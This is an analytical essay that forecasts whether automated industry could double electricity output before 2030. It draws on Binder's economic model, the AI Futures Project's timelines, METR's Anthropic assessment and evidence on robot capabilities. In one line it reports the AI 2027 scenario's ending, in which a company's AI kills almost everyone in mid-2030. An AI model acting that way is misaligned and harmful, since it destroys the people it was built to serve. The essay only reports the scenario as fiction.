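| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |

Saving more than about 70% of GDP makes no difference, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. The United States invests about 18%, so even the 30% row would require a large change. In the fastest case, investment passes 60% of GDP by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for that long. When he let consumption start rising after a year, the first doubling took up to 3.2 years even without construction delays.

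Binder also tested whether the planner could save time by taking apart some of the country's existing buildings and machines, which are worth about $50 trillion. This approach saved at most a few months, because most of them are making things that people need, and many of the rest are houses, which are little use for building factories. Converting car plants could still produce a lot of robots quickly, as Todd suggested, but the model gives little reason to think it would make electricity double sooner.

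Binder estimates that electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again. For the first doubling, four to five years seems a fair reading of the model, since it allows for construction delays and for people who want to consume some of the gains.

### Counting back from 31 December 2029

In the fastest case, electricity output would double by the end of 2029 only if full automation arrived by about August 2027, eight months from now. If the country saves at most half of GDP, the deadline is May 2027. With a half-year construction delay and no limit on saving, the deadline was November 2025. If full automation arrived today, the average construction delay would have to be under about two months for output to double in time.

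The output threshold is slightly easier to meet than this suggests, because it requires electricity output to be growing by about 40% a year, and growth could reach that rate before output has doubled. On a smooth curve through the fastest case's milestones, growth reaches an annual pace of 40% after about 1.6 years. After about 2.1 years, output is 40% higher than it was twelve months before. Full automation could therefore arrive as late as November 2027 and output would still meet the threshold before 2030, or as late as May 2028 if a brief spell of growth at that pace counts. This only helps in the fastest case, because at current machine use growth doesn't reach 40% until after the first doubling.

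A start threshold before 2030 is much more plausible, because one automated complex can be built without doubling the whole economy's electricity output. If investors put 1% of GDP a year into an automated sector, the simple formula puts its output at 0.5% of GDP after one year and 1.3% after two. In a $30 trillion economy, 0.5% is $150 billion a year, which would count as large. The formula ignores construction time, so a year is optimistic. Still, full automation in 2028 could leave enough time to build such a complex, and machinery, the industry it would need most, is one of the quickest to expand.

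The number of robots would also rise early. In the model it starts near zero and passes 20 million in about the fourth year, which Binder finds broadly comparable with Epoch AI's estimates of robot production. By the eighth year there are hundreds of millions. Tens of millions of robots could do a large share of the world's factory work while total electricity output was still less than twice its current level. A boom in robot sales would therefore be poor evidence that the output threshold was close.

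The GDP threshold looks out of reach on these figures. The maximum growth rate in the 71-industry model is 0.71, or 103% a year, and an economy making a quarter of world output would need about 110% to cross the threshold alone. Several large economies would have to accelerate together, and each would have to get through the slow first doubling. Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP because he expects prices to change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

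Binder also does not estimate how likely any of this is. Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with him on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the model starts on the day that machines can do every job and does not predict when that day will come. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were "not close to AGI". If he is right, the output threshold is very unlikely to be met before 2030, however fast an automated economy could eventually grow.

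### Why the first doubling could be quicker

Binder's model keeps technology fixed, so its robots work in factories designed for people. He has also estimated how fast an automated economy could grow if it used whichever past or present production methods suit robots. His central range for the maximum growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from cutting things that only human workers need, such as a mining company's offices, staff lunches and payroll department. Better management would help too. A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one, though Binder attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could fix. Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment would also raise the growth rate, because building machines to last 30 years wastes steel when the economy doubles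 every year.

Old production methods could also help. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery, and the Von Neumann growth rate in the country's tables has more than halved since 1947. A steel mill from 1947 employed more people but tied up less capital per tonne of steel. If robots are cheap, the old mill may be the better design. Letting each industry choose among methods from five different years, along with the other improvements, raises the growth rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

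With k at 3 and f at 13%, the simple formula gives a first doubling in 3.2 years at a growth rate of 1 and in 1.9 years at a growth rate of 2. At the top of Binder's range, output would therefore double by the end of 2029 if full automation arrived in January 2028. But most of the extra speed depends on building different factories, and the factories that exist when automation arrives will still use the old methods, so the gains would come too gradually to have their full effect on the first doubling.

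Construction delays also reduce the gain more as growth gets faster. With a half-year delay, doubling the rate at which capital produces new capital from 2 to 4 a year raises the growth rate only from 1.13 to 1.71, according to the formula that adjusted Forethought's estimate for construction time. AI that shortened construction would therefore help more than these productivity figures suggest, especially in the first few years.

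Better power technology could eventually remove the tightest constraint. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes hypothetical solar panels that would last one year instead of 25 and need far less material. With storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines, such a system could generate as much energy in about ten days as it took to build. With factories and manufacturing delays included, the energy supply could double in about 16 days.

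That design assumes decades of engineering advances and plenty of robot labour, so it is a poor guide to 2029. In a version of the model that leaves out offices and other things for human workers, replacing fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels cuts the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48. Even free energy would raise the rate only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks complicated products such as robots and computer chips might be a tighter limit than energy in a more advanced economy.

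For the next three years, trade and a better starting point seem more important than new technology. Binder's model doesn't let the economy import extra machinery, but a real country could. If investment from home and abroad reached 30% of GDP, the simple formula would give a first doubling in 3.2 years instead of 4.5. By the time AGI arrives, companies will also have built more automated factories and more of the industries that supply them. China has a further advantage because it already makes about half of the world's steel and invests about 40% of its GDP. A model of the American economy probably overstates how long China would need, although nobody has calculated by how much.

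### Why it could be slower

Binder's planner knows from the first day that every job can be automated, and immediately directs machinery to wherever it will produce the most growth. Real investors would have to work out that the technology was reliable, raise money and compete for the same machine tools. Binder expects them to bid up the price of machinery and construction workers, so goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Higher prices would encourage idle factories to restart, but would also raise the cost of early projects. The first automated builders would also still be learning, so construction would probably be slowest at the start, when delays matter most.

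Binder accepts that adopting AI could take years, but argues that this would only delay an industrial explosion, not prevent it. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he writes, so a few years of adoption are "a rounding error". This is a reasonable reply to the claim that explosive growth will never happen, but the delay matters for a 2030 forecast because one year is nearly a third of the time that remains.

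Full automation on the first day is an even stronger assumption. Robots would have to handle everything in the tables, including construction sites, mines, chemical plants and repair shops. Binder replies that people freed from automated jobs could do whatever machines couldn't, which may keep a few missing skills from stopping growth. But retraining and moving those people would take time, and the 2.4-year figure doesn't include any time for that.

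The most detailed objection from readers of the series was about semiconductors. One reader thought that making more of the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, because chip factories are complicated and slow to build, and spending more might not speed up their expansion much. Binder answered that chips would be a small part of an automated economy's capital even if they were expensive, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delays. The reader was not convinced but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion.

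Binder acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail. The model has only 71 industries and groups advanced chips with other electronics, so it could miss a shortage of those chips. It would count a dollar spent on ordinary circuit boards the same as a dollar spent on the hardest chips to make.

Whether chips are a serious obstacle depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At Binder's figure of 130 workers per server, replacing all 13 million American manufacturing workers would take 100,000 servers, or 800,000 AI chips, and the industry already sells millions of these chips a year. At the top of Carlsmith's range, replacing the same workers would take about 100 times as many, or 80 million chips, and replacing workers in construction, mining and transport would take many more. Binder agrees that growth could slow a great deal if AI needs 1,000 times as much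 computing as he estimates. He expects falling computing costs to solve the problem before long, but they would have to fall very quickly to do so before 2030.

Another reader distinguished the most advanced chips, which require extremely specialised lithography machines, from older designs that more factories can make. Robots need many ordinary chips for their motors and sensors, and manufacturers could probably expand that supply fairly quickly. The AI that controls the robots would still depend on advanced chips, and robot makers would have to compete for them with every other company that uses AI.

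## The AI Futures Project: whether capable enough AI arrives in time

In the fastest case of Damon Binder's model, electricity output doubles before 2030 only if machines can do every job by about August 2027. The best-known forecast in which AI arrives early enough to make this conceivable is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a small research group, to produce it. In November 2026 the group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

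### A million robots a month

In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up AI research until, by late 2027, its models are better than people at everything. The company releases a superintelligent model to the public in mid-2028. The United States and China each fear the other's new weapons, so both create special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive the usual permits. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Companies convert existing factories to make robots, and displaced workers build new factories by following the AI's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

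| Date in the scenario | State of the robot economy |
|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | Both countries set up zones and start converting factories |
| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month |
| Late 2029 | The zones are overcrowded, so new ones open around the world |
| Early 2030 | Robots and factories fill all the zones and large parts of the ocean |

These dates belong to an ending in which the company races ahead despite warnings, and the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

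A million robots a month, or 12 million a year, is about 15 times the number of industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install in 2029. If the production rate doubled over the following year, the zones would make another 17 million robots by the end of 2029. That would comfortably meet the start threshold. The output threshold is less certain, because robots use little electricity. If 17 million of them drew half a kilowatt each around the clock, they would use about 75 TWh a year, less than 2% of American consumption. Steel mills, chip factories and data centres would have to account for nearly all the growth in electricity use.

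The authors think the zones would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and faster while they could trade with everyone else. They refer readers to Forethought's work and say they basically agree with it, so their figure isn't independent support for a one-year doubling time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also compare the weight of a factory with the weight of its products. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, Tesla's Shanghai factory, which has 4.5 million square feet, would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, so it would produce its own weight in about five months. But the comparison leaves out the steel mills, battery plants and mines that supply the factory, and a ton of machine tools is probably harder to make than a ton of car. Binder's input-output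 tables are better evidence because they include the suppliers.

The speed of conversion is mostly a guess. In the scenario, conversion is about five times as fast as the switch to making weapons in the Second World War. The authors consider this reasonable if a million superintelligences are organising the work. They also expect the new robot economy to gain a lot by buying or stripping equipment from the human one. Stripping saved little time in Binder's model of a whole economy, but a small zone inside a large economy could gain more, at least until it outgrew its suppliers.

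### Most of the authors expected it to take longer

*AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving in roughly the year its authors thought most likely. Their median dates were later, from 2028 to 2035, because they also gave some weight to much later dates. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028.

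Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s and expected automation to go more slowly. He suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, that means about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

### How the group gets from coding to superintelligence

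The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the simulation behind most of the group's later forecasts. The simulation follows AI through a series of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all of the company's human researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
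| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |

TED-AI is the closest of these to AGI. AGI is easier to reach in one respect, since most jobs don't need a top expert. But TED-AI's definition, unlike AGI's, leaves out cost, so the first TED-AI might be too expensive to run a whole industry.

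The date for the Automated Coder originally came from a measure called the time horizon. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, finds the longest coding tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human. If the time horizon is now H, has to reach H*, and doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂(H* / H) months.

The simulation adjusts this for growth in computing power and research staff, and for the help AI gives its own developers. It also allows the doublings to speed up as AI gets better at long tasks.

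The next stage depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Once AI can write all the code, a company can test ideas faster, but it still has limited computing power for experiments, so its choice of experiments matters more. An AI that can do all the coding and has the research taste of the best human researcher counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher.

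After that, the speed of improvement depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes b times as long as the last. If b is less than 1, any number of doublings fits into

T / (1 − b) years.

If b is 0.7, roughly the value in the group's older model, the total time is 3.3T, and research would speed up enormously before hitting some other limit. In the newer model's median case, b is 1.2 if only research taste improves, so the fifth doubling takes about twice as long as the first. In 38% of simulations, b is below 1. More computing power also helps in the full model, so progress can be fast even when b is above 1.

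The group calls its step from AI research skills to general abilities very rough. The simulation also leaves out the automation of chip-making and the rest of the economy, so its date for TED-AI can't be used to estimate how soon robots could run a steel mill.

### Longer forecasts in 2025, shorter ones in 2026

| When the group made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
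|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) or superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Most of the change came from better modelling rather than disappointing AI progress. The old model had treated software progress as if it never got harder, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI would help researchers. Correcting how the model handled AI's help to researchers added about two years. Slower growth in computing and staff, limited computing for experiments, and revised estimates of other quantities each added about one more. Kokotajlo still expected much the same sequence of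 events as in *AI 2027*, perhaps taking a year or two longer.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The scenario reaches a million robots a month about 45 months after its publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, that would take 60 months, or until April 2030, and at 65% it would take until early 2031. Factory construction wouldn't necessarily slow down in step with AI, but the scenario has little time to spare before the 2030 deadline.

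AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, shortened the forecasts again. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by 4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6 months. The group's medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

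By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. The new methods shortened their timelines only slightly.

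In April, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was still in 2030, but by November he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027. A change of at least two and a half years in seven months suggests that the true uncertainty is larger than any one of these medians implies. It doesn't make the latest forecast wrong, since good forecasters should respond to strong evidence.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

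The November change came mostly from one investigation by METR. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks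 than its competitors'.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Kokotajlo's group estimated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches a simple calculation:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

The same calculation gives only 1.3 with the figure for all developers. METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which corresponds to an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.6 times.

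Making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Researchers also need computing power, and about half of past AI progress came from using more of it. In *AI 2027*, AI has to make algorithm research four times as fast to roughly double the pace of overall progress.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But METR had unusual access and wrote its own conclusions, so its assessment is still much better evidence than a company's claims about itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also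 considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The November 2026 forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
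| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, if software can improve itself ever faster | 2027 |
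| The full simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but several methods use the same company's data, so an error there could bias them all. The last method is especially sensitive to METR's estimate of the speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up makes sense if METR's estimate is right, but if the true figure is 1.3, it selects a few unusually fast runs for no good reason. The AI Futures Project also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the date later.

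Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should shorten, but he was less convinced and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His chance of TED-AI before 2028 should be lower still, because TED-AI is a harder target.

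The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though Lifland and colleagues are campaigning for such a slowdown. If there were a 20% chance of a slowdown large enough to delay TED-AI past 2027, their 35–65% probability would fall to 28–52%. Proposals to slow development have enough support now that this adjustment should be taken seriously.

If TED-AI arrived in December 2027, 24 months would remain before the deadline. It would come four months after Binder's cut-off, which is August 2027 even if robots could immediately do every physical job.

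### Why an expert panel gives dates around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, published very different dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events.

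Part of the gap comes from how the milestones are defined. An AI could count as TED-AI by being at least as good as top experts at virtually all tasks, even if it fell short in a few occupations. The panel's milestone requires every occupation but sets a lower standard within each one, since a 90th-percentile professional is usually well below a top expert. So it isn't obvious which milestone should come first, and it would be hard to explain a twenty-year gap by the difference in definitions.

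Wording can still affect answers more than it logically should. As the AI Futures Project notes, a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The 2026 panel was also asked about occupations, which may have made its dates later.

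The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. Kokotajlo's group changed its dates a lot between then and November, and Lifland changed his by more than two years. Even if the panel moved its medians by five years, they would still be in the 2040s.

Selection probably matters more, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to start an organisation that forecasts it, and to talk mostly with AI researchers who agree. That is a reason to discount the group's dates. But the AI Futures Project argues that most experts haven't thought much about when AGI will arrive, and a panel of busy specialists may lean on the historical record of slow technological change, which is a weaker guide now that AI is doing part of the research on its successor.

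The slowdown condition accounts for some of the remaining difference. Someone who expects governments to restrict advanced AI could accept Lifland's account of the technology and still give a much later date. The panel's condition that the milestone arrives this century narrows the difference, because including the probability panelists assign to "never" or "after 2100" would push the medians later.

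Neither source is good enough to use alone. Kokotajlo's group has studied the question more closely and used newer evidence, while the panel is less influenced by one group's enthusiasm or one company's data. TED-AI before 2028 deserves a substantial probability, but the upper half of the group's range seems too high given a possible slowdown and the weaknesses in the evidence.

### Whether superintelligence would remove the physical limits

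Superintelligence could make Binder's and Forethought's estimates of the first doubling look much too cautious, because both assume roughly today's technology. Forethought treats how fast animals reproduce as an upper bound, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that engineers could design industrial systems without many of the constraints on living organisms. They imagine artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the ocean in two months. If raw materials ran short, superintelligent engineers might find new deposits, mine the seabed and invent better ways to process ore.

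This is a good argument against treating a one-year doubling time as a permanent limit, because 2017 data on American factories' purchases can't show how fast a completely different kind of factory could copy itself.

It is a weaker argument about 2029, because thinking is only part of engineering. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI does a century's worth of thinking in six months by running at 200 times human speed. A metal part in a fatigue test doesn't wear out any sooner because the engineer thinks faster. If thinking takes up a share p of a development project, unlimited thinking speed can shorten the project by a factor of at most

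1 / (1 − p).

A four-year project that is half thinking would still take two years, and one that is 90% thinking would take about five months. Superintelligence could also reduce the remaining time by simulating more experiments and running others in parallel.

How much time this would save depends on the technology, and researchers at Epoch AI point out that nobody has worked out how hard the key technologies are. For example, nobody has a detailed list of the experiments needed for self-replicating nanotechnology, or a good estimate of how many could run at once. Until someone does that work, it is hard to justify confidence either that superintelligence would solve these problems within a year or that it would need decades.

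*AI 2027* includes little exotic technology before 2030. Its early growth comes from converted factories, better robot designs and human builders wearing headsets. In the scenario, the American drug regulator still approves new medicines slowly.

New designs would also have to be built with existing factories. Suppose superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027 and took six months to develop robots that could do every job, leaving 18 months to double output. In Binder's simple formula, the automated sector would have to double about every three months from the start if 13% of GDP went into it, or about every four months if 30% did. Both figures ignore construction delays, which matter most when growth is that fast.

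The start threshold could still be met on this schedule. Superintelligent managers could convert a group of car and parts factories in 2028 and staff them with robots not much better than today's, if those robots could do nearly all of the work.

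## What robots can do in late 2026

In late 2026, a robot can repeat one handling job, such as unloading boxes, for months. General-purpose robots are slower than people and often need help. People still work on the production lines of the newest robot factories. Nearly all of the evidence comes from moving, sorting and packing things, which is a small part of the work of making robots and an even smaller part of the work of building factories.

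### How current robots learn to move

An ordinary industrial arm repeats movements that an engineer programmed. Most new robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA) instead. Developers start with an AI model that already understands pictures and text from the web, then train it on robot data until it can output movements. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, the model learns

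π(A | I, ℓ, q),

the probability of a series of movements A, given the camera images I, a written instruction ℓ and the current position of the robot's joints q. Predicting a short series of movements at once reduces the build-up of small errors. It also lets a model that runs only a few times a second control an arm that needs new commands tens of times a second.

Most of the robot data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the images and movements. The company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of this data. Developers also use simulated robots and first-person video of people working. Nvidia trained its GR00T N1.7 model on 20,000 hours of such video.

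Some robots then improve through practice. In one method, a second model estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and the robot learns to favour the better ones. Physical Intelligence tried this on laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. On the hardest of these tasks, the method more than doubled output per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Kadam and Parsa also describe two weaknesses that matter in a factory. Most VLAs act only on what the cameras show now, with no memory of the previous few seconds. Some that score almost perfectly on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene.

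### Robots at work

Robots are most reliable when they have a single job. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes from trucks and containers and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). DYNA-1, a model that controls two robot arms, succeeded 99.4% of the time over more than 24 hours of continuous commercial work, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

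There is less evidence about humanoids. The best-known trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Figure 02 robot placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. The job required three parts every 84 seconds. The reported totals imply an average of about 150 seconds for three parts, although the robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line. Figure published its targets of over 99% accuracy and no human interventions in a shift, but not the results.

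Figure's claims warrant some caution. Its chief executive said in February 2025 that a "fleet" was already at work in BMW's Spartanburg plant, but BMW told Fortune (2025) that until March a robot had only practised there outside production hours. The next model, Figure 03, is now sorting parts into trolleys at the plant. BMW's head of logistics there said humanoids are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

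Siemens engineers were more open about failure. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister et al., 2026) describes how they trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model to do one packing job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and press it into a box beside the product, low enough for the lid to close. The team recorded 2,535 examples, about 10 hours' worth, and made the job easier with extra lights and fixtures that held the box and bin still.

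The results "did not meet expectations". In the final trials, the robot had one minute for each bag in a pile of 30. The team published a breakdown of the failures but no overall success rate. In one trial, one type of failure made up 7.7% of all failures, or one in 13, so there were at least 13 failures and at most 17 successes. The most common failure was leaving some of the bag's contents on top of the product.

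A public test called PhAIL measured how fast robots worked and how often they needed human help. In April 2026, the best of four open-source VLAs picked and placed objects at 5% of human throughput and ran for about four minutes between human assists, according to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026). In those four minutes, it moved as many objects as a person could move in 12 seconds. If each assist took 30 seconds, the helper could have moved two and a half times as many objects by hand in that time.

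Forethought calculated that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in five months if it worked three times a person's hours at twice the speed. At 5% of human speed, the same robot would do about $6,000 of work a year and take 17 years to pay for itself, not counting the helper's wages. Companies' private models may do better than the open ones in PhAIL, and the field moves fast enough that results from April may be out of date.

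In a less controlled test in November 2026, the Chinese company AGIBOT put six humanoids in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, reports that four finished the shift. One couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and another couldn't stock shelves. The six robots handled 1,730 tasks in total, or about one every five minutes per robot if all six had worked the whole day.

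Customers are still buying humanoid robots cautiously. Denain and Rivière found that most sales are for research or marketing. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Cost is one obstacle. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) cites a public filing that puts the real cost of one robot near $51 an hour on a single shift. Running three shifts could cut that to about $17 if nearly all the costs are fixed, but at that price the robot would compete with an American manual worker only if it worked about as fast.

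### Factories where robots help make robots

UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, opened a humanoid factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. The factory can make 10,000 robots a year and finish one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). At that pace, it could make around 50,000 a year if it ran around the clock and had enough parts and customers.

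UBTECH's own humanoids work in its humanoid factory, where they mostly move goods. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) lists their jobs as unstacking, stacking goods on pallets, loading and transport, all done alongside human operators. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that robots help with testing and storage. Assembly takes place at rotating workbenches and involves human staff, fixed robotic arms and delivery vehicles. UBTECH's announcement doesn't specify which assembly steps are done by people and which by machines, so the slogan "robots build robots" is a poor guide to how much labour the plant has saved.

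People also test the finished humanoids at a factory in Foshan, as People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows. In the United States, Figure's *BotQ* set out a plan for the company's humanoids to assemble key components and carry materials in its own factory. That factory now completes one robot an hour, with more than 150 workstations and 50 inspection points. But Figure says its new robots are going to research, data collection, housework trials and commercial development, and doesn't mention assembly.

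A final assembly line with no people wouldn't meet the start threshold by itself, because Figure buys from hundreds of suppliers and UBTECH's Liuzhou plant doesn't smelt steel or make chips.

### Whether AI that can work remotely can also work physically

Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough but control is not. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, an AI with the same abilities should be able to as well.

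He expects AGI to have those abilities because remote jobs already demand them. Mechanical engineers have to predict how objects behave, and animators need a detailed sense of movement. Robots' hands could be simple, since amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Robots could also have tools mounted directly on their arms.

The argument is nearly true by definition, because operating a robot from another building is a remote job. That makes it less useful for forecasting. The AI Futures Project's milestones for 2027 mostly concern research, and an AI could replace every researcher at an AI company and still be too slow or clumsy to control a robot arm on a production line.

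Remote control is also weaker evidence about ordinary factory work than Binder suggests. As he notes, it was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so it didn't have to be as fast or cheap as a worker on the spot. The Siemens project is a more direct test. In a mock-up at a Siemens research lab, before the factory trials, people operating the arms couldn't consistently shake a bag to settle its contents or curl it to fit the box, so human intelligence wasn't enough to do these steps reliably with that equipment.

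The remote-control system may have caused some of the difficulty, because even small delays make an operator overcorrect. An AI running beside the robot would have less delay. The Siemens team also found another way to do the job, using one arm to lift the bag so that gravity settled the contents and the other to press it into the box. This supports Binder's view that changing the process can make up for clumsy hands, although the redesigned process still failed too often.

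### The argument about touch

The best-known case against humanoids is *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. Brooks argues that companies are training robots on the wrong data, because videos of people working don't record what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip.

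Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. He concludes that dexterity needs a level of touch sensing that nobody has yet built. He argues that speech recognition and image labelling succeeded after engineers spent decades learning to record sound and pictures in a useful form, and that nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch.

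The match experiment is weaker evidence about factory work than it seems, because the woman did light the match. A machine that took four times as long as a person but worked three times the hours would do three-quarters of a person's daily work. The woman did have advantages over a robot, though, including the feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice.

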